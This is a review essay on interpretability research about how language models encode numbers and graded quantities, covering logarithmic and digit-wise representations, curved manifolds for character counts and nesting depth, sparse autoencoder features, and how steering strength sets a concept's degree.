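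In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) gave Llama 2 and Mistral models addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits. Linear probes predicted the numbers with high correlations at every layer, and small neural networks used as probes did no better.

The probes predicted the logarithm of each number, although the title suggests a linear scale. If w·x + b = log₂ n, equal steps along w multiply n by equal factors. The result shows that a straight line through activation space can represent a number's magnitude with logarithmic spacing.

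A high R² is also easy to get with these numbers, because a probe could get one from a number's length in digits alone. If numbers of each length are spread evenly over their range, the base-10 logarithm has a variance of 0.065 within a length and 6.67 between lengths, so length alone would give an R² of 6.67/6.73, or 0.99. Probes at the first layer mostly reflected length. To check whether the probes captured more than that, Zhu and colleagues trained others to predict a random number of the same length that was not in the problem, and these did worse than the probes for the real numbers. The probes for the real numbers still came within 1% of the right value for fewer than half of the numbers at every layer.

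AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, argued that models represent numbers on a logarithmic scale. They took groups of numbers near 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and compared the gaps between the groups' average positions along one direction. The scale is linear if each gap is ten times the one before, and logarithmic if all the gaps are equal. They also tested random letter strings of matching lengths to see whether the order came only from length.

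| Model | Rho, numbers | Rho, letters | Gap ratio, first principal component | Gap ratio, partial least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 0.89 | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 0.56 | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.93 | 0.57 | 1.33 | 1.93 |

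The two rho columns are for the first principal component, along which the spacing is close to logarithmic or even more compressed. The partial least squares directions have wider gaps between large numbers because AlQuabeh and colleagues fitted them to the numbers themselves. The same model can therefore seem to have different scales depending on how one finds the direction.

In Pythia and Mistral, letter strings were ordered by length almost as well as the numbers were ordered, so the order of the numbers may partly reflect how long they are. In every model, however, the first component explained more of the variance for numbers than for letter strings, so numbers are not represented just like any other string.

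### One circle for each digit

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) starts with the errors models make in arithmetic. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. For a sum of 833, an answer such as 823 or 633 was more likely than 834. If the model added numbers by their positions on a line, noise should produce answers close to the right one.

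The model also compared pairs of numbers that differed in one digit, such as 121 and 171. It was right for 94% of pairs that differed in the units, 97% in the tens and 92% in the hundreds. If it compared numbers by their positions on a number line, the pairs that differed in the hundreds should have been the easiest, because they are the farthest apart.

Levy and Geva trained a separate probe for each digit t, which had to predict a point on a circle:

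(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10)).

On new numbers, these probes recovered every digit correctly 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. A probe that placed the whole number on a single circle was correct less than 1% of the time. Mistral's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, but Llama's has a single token for every number up to 999, so Llama's digit structure does not simply come from how its text is split.

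A circle has no lowest or highest point, and 9 is next to 0, so a circular representation is not monotonic even for a single digit. It is good for exact values, however. Levy and Geva note that a 1% error can turn 120 into 121 on a number line but is too small to turn any digit on a circle into its neighbour.

Levy and Geva tested whether Llama uses the circles by moving a digit to the opposite side, which adds 5 and drops any carry. Moving the 7 in 375, for example, should give 325. When the model then completed "375 + 0 =", it gave exactly the intended answer in 10 to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and about half of its answers were close to the intended number. Shifting the representation along a linear direction toward the same target worked less than 1% of the time. The circles therefore have some effect on the answer, but Levy and Geva acknowledge that, given the low success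 rate, the model may also use other representations.

### Weber's law and the frequency of numbers

People find it easier to tell 10 dots from 12 than 100 dots from 102. Weber's law says that the smallest difference they can notice is a constant fraction of the quantity:

Δs/s = k.

A logarithmic scale explains this pattern. Suppose the mind represents a quantity s at position f(s), and can tell two quantities apart only if their positions differ by at least ε. A small change Δs in the quantity shifts its position by about f′(s)Δs. If f(s) = log s, then f′(s) = 1/s, and the smallest noticeable difference is Δs = εs.

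A logarithmic scale can also be efficient. If an axis has limited room, common values should get more of it than rare ones. In the simplest version of this idea, the slope f′(s) is proportional to the frequency p(s), so f(s) is a logarithm if p(s) is proportional to 1/s. Numbers from 1 to 10, from 10 to 100 and from 100 to 1,000 are then equally common, so each range gets a third of an axis that runs from 1 to 1,000.

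Cacioli counted 6 million whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 in web text and found that their frequency fell roughly as 1/s^0.77. The simple rule then gives

f(s) ∝ s^0.23,

which makes each tenfold range about 1.7 times as long as the one before. This is far from linear, but it is not quite logarithmic. When Cacioli fitted a power of s to the models' distances between numbers, the best exponent was about 0.01, which is practically a logarithm. The models compressed large numbers more than the simple rule predicts. Cacioli argues that the theory allows roughly logarithmic scales for a range of frequencies, but nobody has tested it by training models on text with a different distribution of numbers.

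### Logarithmic distances in 96 combinations

Cacioli measured the distances between activations for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, 19 durations from a second to a year, and 14 lengths from a metre to 1,000 kilometres, in the deeper half of the layers of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. For example, Cacioli compared the distance between the activations for 20 and 200 with both |200 − 20| and |log 200 − log 20|.

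The logarithmic scale fitted better than the linear scale in all 96 combinations of model, domain and layer. Its rank correlations with the models' distances ranged from 0.68 to 0.96. For numbers in Llama, they were 0.93 to 0.96, compared with 0.51 to 0.69 for the linear scale. The 96 results are not independent, because neighbouring layers have similar activations. However, a third model, Qwen 2.5 7B, gave the same result for numbers.

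The test cannot show that the scale is exactly logarithmic, because other smooth compressed scales would produce similar distances. For durations in Llama, a power of s fitted better than the logarithm in 9 of 16 layers. The number of digits explained 8 to 15% of the variation in distances that the logarithm did not, while the logarithm explained 55 to 63% that the number of digits did not.

Representations of numbers in ordinary text are less orderly. Bassi and Tomar collected numbers from web pages and tried to predict each one's order of magnitude. Their best test R² was 0.54 to 0.69, depending on the model. Explaining 90% of the variance in the average activations for different orders of magnitude took four or five principal components, and the averages showed no clear progression from small to large. Cacioli put every number in the same few sentences, whereas a number on a web page may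 be a price, a date or part of an address. A model may represent magnitude differently, or less strongly, in each case.

### How one curve can fit both scales

Zhu and colleagues' probes predicted logarithms, which resolves part of the dispute. The range of numbers also matters. The number 500 is 90% of the way along a logarithmic scale from 1 to 1,000, but the year 1950 is 50.6% of the way along one from 1900 to 2000, almost the same position as on a linear scale. Researchers therefore cannot use modern birth years to determine which scale a model uses.

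A wide range of numbers can also look logarithmic and linear at the same time. Suppose the activation for n has two parts, log₁₀ n and n/5000:

| Number | First part | Second part | Distance from the previous number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0002 | |
| 10 | 1 | 0.002 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.2 | 1.02 |

These points lie on one smooth curve. The distances between them are almost perfectly logarithmic, because the first part is much larger than the second. But a linear probe can still recover the number exactly by giving the first part zero weight and multiplying the second by 5,000. Principal component analysis would find the logarithmic direction, while a method fitted to the numbers would favour the linear one, much as AlQuabeh and colleagues found.

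By the same reasoning, a model could also represent digits by adding small circles for the units, tens and hundreds, without greatly changing the distances between numbers of very different sizes. The position along the main direction would give a rough magnitude, and the circles would give the exact value. Different directions can space numbers differently, so a model need not have a single spacing.

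### Clear order without competence

Cacioli also asked the models to compare quantities in different forms, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy rose from 75% when the larger quantity was 1.05 times the smaller to 89% when it was three times as large, as Weber's law suggests. Its estimated threshold was a difference of about 20%, within the range reported for people, but the uncertainty range was 4% to 36%. Mistral was right 74.8% of the time, but its accuracy depended more on the absolute difference than on the ratio.

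Both models performed at chance when they compared durations or lengths, with accuracies of 47 to 50%, although their activations had a logarithmic order for both quantities. Cacioli concludes that a clear order in the activations does not guarantee competence.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because the questions mixed units. To compare 200 days with a year, a model has to convert one into the other. The activations for equal durations in different units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes, were less similar than those for different durations in the same unit. So the apparent order of durations may partly be an order of units, from seconds to days. Cacioli had planned to repeat the test with a single unit if this happened, but did not.

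Accuracy also depended on the prompt format. Mistral scored exactly 50% on one set of comparisons between ordinary digits because it favoured one answer position, but both models compared digits with more than 97% accuracy in the prompts for the patching experiment. A model can therefore fail a set of questions because of their format rather than because of how it represents or compares the quantities.

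### Changing the magnitude at different layers

To test whether the models use the order, Cacioli fitted a probe to the logarithms of the 26 numbers and moved activations along the probe's direction. Because the activations had 4,096 dimensions and there were only 26 numbers, the probe fitted perfectly at every layer, and many other directions would have fitted equally well. Cacioli checked that the first principal component also followed the logarithm, with a correlation above 0.80, but did not try several alternative directions.

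| Model and layer | Average change in probability | Compared with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 5 | 0.028 | 4.07 times |
| Llama, layer 23 | 0.001 or 0.011 | 1.22 times |
| Mistral, layer 13 | 0.011 | 2.85 times |
| Mistral, layer 22 | 0.001 | 2.29 times |

In Llama, the push had a specific effect at layer 5, which grew with the size of the push. At layer 23, where the logarithmic order was clearest, the push had little more effect than a random one. This late effect is listed as 0.001 in the paper's table but 0.011 in its text, so it is unclear whether the effect almost vanished or fell by about 60%. The contrast between layers is also weaker in Mistral, where the late push still had more than twice the effect of a random one.

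Cacioli interprets this to mean that late layers contain the order but do not use it for the comparison. Alternatively, the information may already have moved to another token. When Zhu and colleagues replaced whole activations in Mistral during addition, replacing them at the tokens of the input numbers had a large effect before layer 14 and little after layer 20, while replacing them at the last token of the prompt showed the opposite pattern. Pushing the activation at a number's own token in a late layer could therefore fail even if the model had used the number's magnitude earlier.

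Their experiments show more clearly that probes can read information that has little effect on the model's output. Probes could read the first number at every later token, including ordinary words, but replacing the activations at most of those tokens hardly changed the model's sum.

Replacing activations at the digits had a surprisingly local effect. In 5678 + 1234, the activation at the 6 was replaced with the one from the second digit of 9999. A probe could read the value of all the digits so far at that token, which would now be 99. But the model answered 7212, which is 5978 + 1234, as if only the 6 had become a 9. This supports the digit-by-digit account, at least for a model that tokenizes each digit separately.

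Zhu and colleagues also pushed the model's activations along the probe's direction for the answer, at the last token in layers 14 to 19. The model gave a larger answer in 73% of cases. For 2936 + 3519, for example, it answered 12,515 instead of 6,455. They used only one size of push, always upwards, and counted any larger answer as a success, so the result shows that the direction affects the answer but not that the answer rises gradually as the push grows.

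### Knowing which number is larger without saying so

*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* examined a simpler failure. The models had to say which of two numbers was larger when one was in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. They could compare numbers in the same notation perfectly. The researchers also trained a linear probe to answer from the activation at the end of the question. The table shows accuracy in percent:

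| Model | Stated answer | Probe | Stated answer after training | After training with the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 50.8 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0 | 96.4 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 53.4 | 93.5 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 57.8 | 95.6 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 64.2 | 97.4 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
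| Qwen3 8B | 70.0 | 98.9 | 96.2 | 99.0 |

The first two columns are not directly comparable, because the probe was trained on many examples of the task and the model saw only one. Before training, Llama 2 and Mistral almost always chose the second number, apparently copying the example in the prompt. After training, the models' own answers came much closer to the probe's. The gap between the first two columns therefore shows that the models had information they did not use in their answers, but not that they were unable to use it. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, was 94% accurate when given one example.

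Probes could also read each number's magnitude. In Mistral, the median error was 2.3% on the artificial questions and 19% on numbers in scientific papers, where R² fell to 0.51. One direction worked for both ordinary decimals and scientific notation if the probe had trained on both. A probe trained only on decimals had an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on decimals. Finding a direction that fits both notations does not show that the model itself uses it as a common scale.

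The comparison seems to involve more than subtracting two readable positions. When the numbers differed by less than about 15%, comparing the two predicted magnitudes was no better than guessing. In four of the seven models, a probe trained directly on the comparison did much better on close pairs.

For the last column, the researchers trained each model both to answer correctly and to make the comparison easier for a linear probe to read. This raised average accuracy from 91.6% to 94.8%, although Llama 3.1's accuracy fell slightly. The gain suggests that a clearer internal comparison helps the model answer, but the researchers did not test this by changing the representation while the model was answering.

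### The shape of numbers in arithmetic

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, examined how three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters (GPT-J, Llama 3.1 and Pythia) add and multiply two-digit numbers. For each of 108 quantities, such as the two inputs, their digits, the carries and the answer, they compared several possible shapes for its representation at the equals sign, including a line, a circle and a helix.

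A helix combines the linear and digit-by-digit accounts. For a number v, its points are

(v, cos(2πv/10), sin(2πv/10)).

The first coordinate rises steadily as the number goes from 0 to 99, while the other two go round a circle once every ten numbers. A linear probe can recover the size of the number from the first coordinate, and a circular probe can recover its last digit from the other two. The numbers 20 and 30 are at the same point on the circle but have different first coordinates.

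In all 338 comparisons where one shape was clearly best, that shape was a ribbon or a torus. A ribbon is a helix whose circles grow or shrink as the number rises, and a torus combines two circles. Ribbons were most common for quantities that span a wide range, such as the inputs and their sum. A line was never clearly best, so a single ordered direction leaves out an important part of how these models represent numbers during arithmetic.

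Kumar and colleagues then tested whether a shape found for one quantity came from a related quantity. For example, in 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit of the answer depends only on 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for the last digit might be detecting this smaller product. They removed the directions of such related quantities from the activations and attributed a shape to the original quantity only if the evidence for that shape became stronger.

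Each test covered one combination of model, task, layer, quantity and way of preparing the activations. Without special preparation, 89% of the 1,620 combinations had activations that varied with the quantity more than chance would predict. Of the 1,330 combinations that reached the ownership test, only 19% passed. The test is strict because a quantity that depends entirely on another will usually fail, even if the model represents it for good reason.

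Finally, they removed each shape's directions, which lowered the models' arithmetic accuracy by an average of 7.7 percentage points. Removing all the directions the probe had found lowered it by 12.6 points. The output depended noticeably on the shape in 41% of the cases where the shape belonged to the quantity and 42% of those where it did not. Only 46 of the 1,330 combinations passed every test. The thresholds were strict and the tests covered only the equals sign, so the models may use many of the other shapes in ways the tests missed.

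## Character counts and nesting depth on curved paths

The helices that models use in arithmetic are curves, yet a linear probe can still read a number's size from them. A half-circle shows how this is possible. Suppose five frequency words lie at equal steps around a half-circle of radius 1, and we project them onto its diameter:

| Word | Angle | Position along the diameter | Height above the diameter |
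|---|---|---|---|
| never | 0° | −1 | 0 |
| rarely | 45° | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| sometimes | 90° | 0 | 1 |
| often | 135° | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| always | 180° | 1 | 0 |

The order is perfect, although no three of the points lie on a straight line. The spacing is wrong, because the steps are 0.29 at the ends and 0.71 in the middle. This is easy to miss with a linear probe for the angle, because its R² is still 96/π⁴, or about 0.986, for many points at equal steps around the half-circle.

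The curve matters much more if we try to move along the scale. The point halfway between "never" and "always" is the centre of the circle, which is equally far from every point on the curve, so it is no closer to "sometimes" than to "never". *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar problem in a language model that was predicting numbers. Moving in a straight line from activations for a distribution centred on 300 towards those for one centred on 700 produced a distribution that was too wide when its centre reached 500. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares steering in a straight line with the alternative of steering along the curve.

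### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) reports a curved scale in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. A manifold here is a smooth curve or surface. The paper studies how the model predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. People can see when a line is nearly full, but the model receives only tokens, so it has to calculate how many characters the line already contains, how wide the lines are and whether the next word will fit.

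The researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model usually predicted the breaks in the right places. A linear probe on an early layer predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985. A perfect half-circle would give almost exactly the same value, so we can't tell from this result whether the counts lie on a straight line.

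The average activations for each character count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve. Six principal components of these averages explained 95% of the variance, and the curve looked like a helix in the first three. The model's count is approximate, since probes for the exact count had a typical error of 5 characters.

### Why a curve helps

One advantage of a curve is room. Models rescale activations between processing steps, so they can't easily represent a higher count with an ever longer vector. Suppose all 150 counts have to lie within one unit of the origin. On a straight line, neighbouring counts can be at most 2/149, or 0.013, apart. Around a circle, they can be 0.042 apart. In six dimensions, a curve can go round three circles at different speeds:

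(cos φ, sin φ, cos 2φ, sin 2φ, cos 3φ, sin 3φ)/√3.

Every point is still one unit from the origin, but neighbours are now 0.09 apart, almost seven times as far as on the line. This invented curve is a loop, with 150 next to 1, whereas the model's curve has two ends. Giving every count its own perpendicular dimension would separate the counts even better, but it would use 150 dimensions, and 42 would be no more similar to 43 than to 120.

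The drawback is that similarity no longer falls steadily with distance. On the six-dimensional curve, the cosine similarity between two counts is −0.44 when they are 30 places apart, 0 at 50 places and −0.33 at 75. Gurnee and colleagues found similar ripples in Claude. The ripples also appeared in a simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, in which each point attracted its nearest neighbours in the sequence and repelled the rest. If a scale curves this way, an item's similarity to the top of the scale can be a poor measure of its degree.

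A curve also lets later layers compute more functions of a degree. Along a straight line, a linear readout can only rise or fall steadily. On the half-circle, the height above the diameter is greatest for "sometimes" and zero for "never" and "always", so a linear readout can pick out the middle of the scale. Modell and colleagues argue more generally that, with enough dimensions, a curve can make the square, cube and higher powers of a value available to linear readouts.

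### Comparing the count with the line width

Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head transforms the vectors for these tokens, computes the dot product of the current token's vector with each earlier token's vector, and takes information mainly from the tokens with the largest dot products.

If counts and line widths lay on a straight line, the dot product would multiply them. A count of 40 on a 45-character line would give 1,800, and a count of 60 on a 150-character line would give 9,000, even though the second line is much further from full. On a unit circle, the dot product of points at angles a and b is cos(a − b), which depends only on the difference between the angles. An attention head can rotate one set of points so that the dot product is largest when the width exceeds the count by a particular amount.

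Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads in Claude that compare the current line's character count with the line width. In the activations, the probe vectors for counts and widths had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After one head's transformation, each count's vector aligned almost perfectly with the vector for a slightly larger width, so the head attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. That head alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets together cover the whole range.

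In its late layers, the model represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, such a boundary identified line breaks with an area under the curve of 0.91, where guessing would score 0.5.

Other heads compute the count. In the first layer, the output of each important head lies almost along a straight line, and the curve appears only when the model adds the outputs. Each head roughly multiplies the number of tokens since the last line break by the average token length, then adjusts for unusually long or short tokens. Five heads in this layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. Over the first four layers, each count becomes easier to distinguish from its neighbours.

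### Changing the count

Gurnee and colleagues used a passage wrapped at 50 characters to test whether the model uses the curve. The last line had 42 characters, too many for the next word, "aluminum", to fit. In three early layers, they subtracted the average activation for the current count and added the average for another count. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break. They tried a range of counts, which tests a graded representation better than trying just one, but the output was only a choice between breaking the line and continuing it.

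Removing the six-dimensional subspace made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on its predictions of other tokens. Inserting the characters "@@" into the passage also disrupted the count and the model's prediction. These characters act as a separator in records of code changes, and some counting heads read from them as if they were a line break. Most of the 180 character pairs tested had only a moderate effect.

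*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar helix in Llama 3.1 8B. Two of its dimensions trace a circle, while the third rises almost steadily with the count, so the helix contains an ordered direction. Removing all three dimensions sharply increased the model's errors, but removing three random dimensions had no effect.

They then trained one copy of the model to predict line breaks and another only to bring its activations closer to an ideal helix:

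| Version | Average error in characters | Fit to an ideal helix (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13.5 | 0.69 |
| Trained on line breaks | 4.6 | 0.73 |
| Trained only on the helix | 7.3 | 0.93 |

Training on the shape alone almost halved the error, but the version with the best helix was not the most accurate. When Todd and colleagues patched the improved helix from either trained version into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9, so most of the improvement must depend on changes outside these three dimensions. A model can also have a good internal count and still give the wrong answer. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) traces counting errors to a mismatch between a model's internal count and the part that turns activations into words.

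### Brackets, indentation and tables

Bassi and Tomar looked for similar curves in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B. They studied the nesting depth of brackets, the indentation of Python code, the rows and columns of tables, and the order of magnitude of numbers on web pages. The table gives the range of the three models' best scores on test data, and the number of principal components that explain 90% of the variance in the average activations:

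| Property | Probe score on test data | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Table column | 98–99.6% | 1 |
| Bracket depth | 53–57% | 1 |
| Indentation | 94–95% | 2–3 |
| Table row | 75–82% | 1–4 |
| Order of magnitude | R² of 0.54–0.69 | 4–5 |

Only the representation of table columns is both nearly one-dimensional and easy to decode on new data. Bracket depth looks just as one-dimensional, but its probes were wrong on almost half of the test tokens. The score gives no credit for near misses, such as mistaking depth 4 for depth 5, so the depths may be better ordered than the score suggests.

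However, the single component for brackets may barely reflect the order of depths. In the smaller Gemma model, the average activations for depths 2 to 10 pointed in nearly the same direction, while depth 0 stood apart. A single outlier can make one component explain most of the variance. Suppose ten averages each lie one unit from their common centre, and an eleventh lies ten units from that centre, at right angles to the differences among the ten. The first component then explains about 90% of the variance, but it only separates the eleventh average from the others. In Qwen, the first component explained 95% of the variance at one layer even for orders of magnitude, which showed no clear progression.

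Bassi and Tomar conclude that bracket depth is in place from the start, because the model can compute it from the bracket token itself, whereas attention heads build up the orders for indentation and table rows. But the first component's share rose over the layers for all three, including brackets. The explanation for brackets is also odd, because depth depends on all the earlier brackets, so the same opening bracket can start the first level or the fifth.

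They also measured how much each head's transformation rearranges the distances between the averages, where 0 means no change. For indentation, the highest score was 0.80 in Qwen and 0.21 and 0.33 in the Gemma models. Qwen's strongest heads kept the indentation levels in order, with rank correlations of at least 0.77. For orders of magnitude, Qwen's highest score was 0.72, but the rank correlations were at most 0.23. The measure covers how a head selects earlier tokens, not what it adds to the activation, so it is weak evidence that these heads create the order.

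In Bassi and Tomar's patching test, replacing the three main directions for indentation lowered probe accuracy by 49 to 67 percentage points. This shows where the information is, but not that the models use it when they indent code.

### Features that share out a scale

Sparse autoencoders can also describe a position on a curve, using the set of active features and the strength of each. One feature might activate more strongly as the degree rises, or several features might each respond to part of the range.

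Gurnee and colleagues found ten features in Claude that were each active over a different range of character counts. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges were wider at higher counts. At most counts, two features were active at once. The researchers compare these features to place cells, neurons in mammals' brains that respond to particular locations.

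Features like these can still provide an ordered direction. Suppose three features peak at counts of 20, 40 and 60, and each fades to zero by the next one's peak. At a count of 50, the second and third are half active. Weighting each feature by the count at its peak gives 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 60 = 50. The weighted sum rises steadily as the count goes from 20 to 60, although the middle feature rises and then falls.

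Bassi and Tomar counted both kinds of feature in the Gemma models. From each autoencoder, they took the 20 features whose activity differed most between values. They called a feature selective if its peak was more than three times its average, and monotonic if it rose or fell more or less steadily:

| Property | Selective, 2B model | Monotonic, 2B model | Selective, 9B model | Monotonic, 9B model |
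|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 15 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Indentation | 7 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Table row | 8 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Order of magnitude | 12 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Monotonic features are always the minority, but the counts come from the layer with the most selective features, which may favour selective features over monotonic ones. Some monotonic features may also carry little information about degree. A feature active only at depth 0 counts as monotonic because its activation never rises as depth increases, and Bassi and Tomar found several features that mainly detected zero in more than one task.

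No features were monotonic in order of magnitude at any layer tested. An ordered direction could still exist, because a weighted sum of selective features can produce one.

The autoencoder itself may partly determine how many features share a scale. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small autoencoders on points around a circle. Adding features kept improving the training score, with each feature covering a shorter arc. A large autoencoder could therefore use its features to divide up common curves instead of representing rarer concepts. In one simulation, an autoencoder with 100 million features found only 3 million distinct concepts.

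The division stopped early when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they would if a concept could be more or less strongly present. Michaud and colleagues do not settle which case applies to real autoencoders. In Claude, dictionaries of different sizes divided the character counts in much the same way, which suggests that the division does not depend only on dictionary size.

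Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, tested five types of autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B. They found that each curve was spread over many overlapping and partly redundant features. This is a mixture of the ideal case, where a small group of features is active together at every point and reconstructs the whole curve, and the opposite extreme, where each feature covers a separate stretch. On the curve for calendar years, some features were active for years with a particular last digit and others carried information about the decade, so one has to combine them to read the year.

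Bhalla and colleagues recovered some scales without labels by grouping features that tended to appear together or to exclude each other. The groups included one for temperature and one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. When they moved activations between the averages for different temperatures, the model's descriptions of the temperature changed smoothly.

Weak activity in a feature need not mean a mild degree, even if the feature's activity rises with degree. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, describe a feature that responded to documentation inside Python code at most strengths, but to unrelated text at its weakest. When they restricted features to on or off, the reconstructions became less accurate, so a feature's strength carries information, but that information may be about something other than degree.

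### Distance along the curve

On the half-circle, "never" and "always" are 2 units apart in a straight line but π, or about 3.14, along the curve. Modell and colleagues argue that the distance along the curve is the meaningful one. They define a feature as a metric space, which is a set of values with a distance between each pair. For example, the distance between two dates could be the number of years separating them, and the distance between two hues could be measured around a colour wheel.

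They assume that the representation changes continuously with the value and that no two values share a representation. A scale from low to high then becomes a curve that keeps the values in order, however much it bends. They also assume that for values a small distance d apart, cosine similarity depends only on that distance:

cosine similarity = g(d²), with g′(0) < 0.

If the vectors have length one, the squared distance between two of them is 2 − 2g(d²). For small d, g(d²) is approximately 1 + g′(0)d², so the distance between the vectors is approximately

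√(−2g′(0)) × d.

A long path along the curve is made up of many small steps, and the length of each step is the distance between its two values multiplied by the same factor. Length along the curve is therefore proportional to the distance between values, though the straight-line distance between the representations of far-apart values may not be.

Modell and colleagues tested this on the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small. The years were in almost perfect order along the curve, with a Spearman's rho above 0.99, but they were not evenly spaced, and recent years were further apart. Distances along the curve fitted much better, with a correlation of 0.99, when the researchers placed each year at log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. On this scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the one from 1900 to 1910.

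Researchers introduced the logarithmic scale after the even one had failed, which shows how flexible the theory is. If we define the distance between two values as the length of the curve between them, the lengths will match for any smooth curve. Testing the theory on a scale such as warm, hot and scorching would require distances from another source, such as people's ratings of how much hotter each word is than the last.

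## Setting a degree by steering strength

If a model uses position along a direction to represent the degree of a concept, we should be able to set the degree by choosing how much of the direction to add. Steering with a coefficient α moves an activation's position by α. Suppose warm, hot and scorching are at positions 2, 3 and 6. A coefficient of 1 moves warm to hot's position, so the model should describe warm bathwater as hot. A coefficient of 4 moves warm to scorching's position, so the model should describe the same water as scorching.

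The weak form of this prediction is that the degree in the output never falls as α grows. The strong form is that equal steps in α produce equal steps in the output. Steering along sentiment and birth-year directions roughly fitted the weak form, although the birth year sometimes fell as α grew.

### More intense or only more frequent

Suppose a model describes a bath 100 times. If steering raises the number that say "hot" from 20 to 40, the model mentions heat more often but at the same intensity. If steering changes "hot" to "scalding", the intensity increases. Steering can also raise the probability of "hot" without changing the output, for example from 1% to 5% in a model that always gives its most likely word.

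Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out how word probabilities should change in a simplified model that turns activations directly into predictions. The steering vector is the difference of averages between texts with and without a concept. Let p(z) be the probability of word z without steering. Let M(z) be the average log probability of z after texts with the concept, minus its average after texts without it. Their assumptions imply that the steered probability is proportional to

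p(z) × e^(αM(z)).

A word becomes more likely as long as its M is above the average M of the model's possible next words, weighted by their current probabilities. Steering keeps raising that average, so most words rise, peak and fall. Here is an invented case in which M is 0 for "fine", 1 for "pleased" and 2 for "ecstatic":

| α | fine | pleased | ecstatic | pleased or ecstatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
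| 0 | 90% | 10% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 2 | 53% | 44% | 3% | 47% |
| 4 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 90% |
| 6 | 0.4% | 20% | 80% | 99.6% |
| 8 | 0% | 3% | 97% | 100% |

As the coefficient increases, more intense words replace milder ones, so the coefficient sets a degree. The last column, which measures only whether the output is joyful, levels off while "ecstatic" is still replacing "pleased". The order of the words depends on M rising with intensity, which the theory does not guarantee.

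Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured this yes-or-no version. At each strength, models wrote 32 completions of each of 12 prompts, and a judge model decided whether each completion expressed a concept such as joy or evil. The share of completions expressing the concept usually followed an S-shaped curve, as the theory predicts. The exceptions arose partly because punctuation sometimes became the most likely next token. These curves show how often a concept appears, not how strongly it is expressed. Under very strong steering towards joy, the most likely words included both "happiness" and "ecstatic", so steering far along a direction does not necessarily favour only the most extreme words.

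Steering also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. In theory, the extra error grows in proportion to α² for small coefficients, so doubling the coefficient quadruples the extra error. Tests on a million tokens of web text showed the U-shaped curve this implies. At very large coefficients, the error levels off because models rescale their activations. Once αv is much larger than the original activation, the output depends almost entirely on v, whatever the prompt.

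### Rise, peak and collapse

A judge that scores a trait from 0 to 100 comes closer to measuring intensity. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) used one while steering Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles and personas such as a vegan advocate, with coefficients from 1 to 20. Trait scores generally rose at first, peaked at a low or moderate coefficient and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at large coefficients. A minority of traits, mostly those involving format or style, benefited from stronger steering.

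A judge can hardly detect vegan advocacy in incoherent text, so the fall in trait scores does not show that the direction cannot represent stronger degrees of the trait. The coefficient at which scores peak also depends on the quality of the vector. For the vegan persona, vectors built from more examples worked best at larger coefficients.

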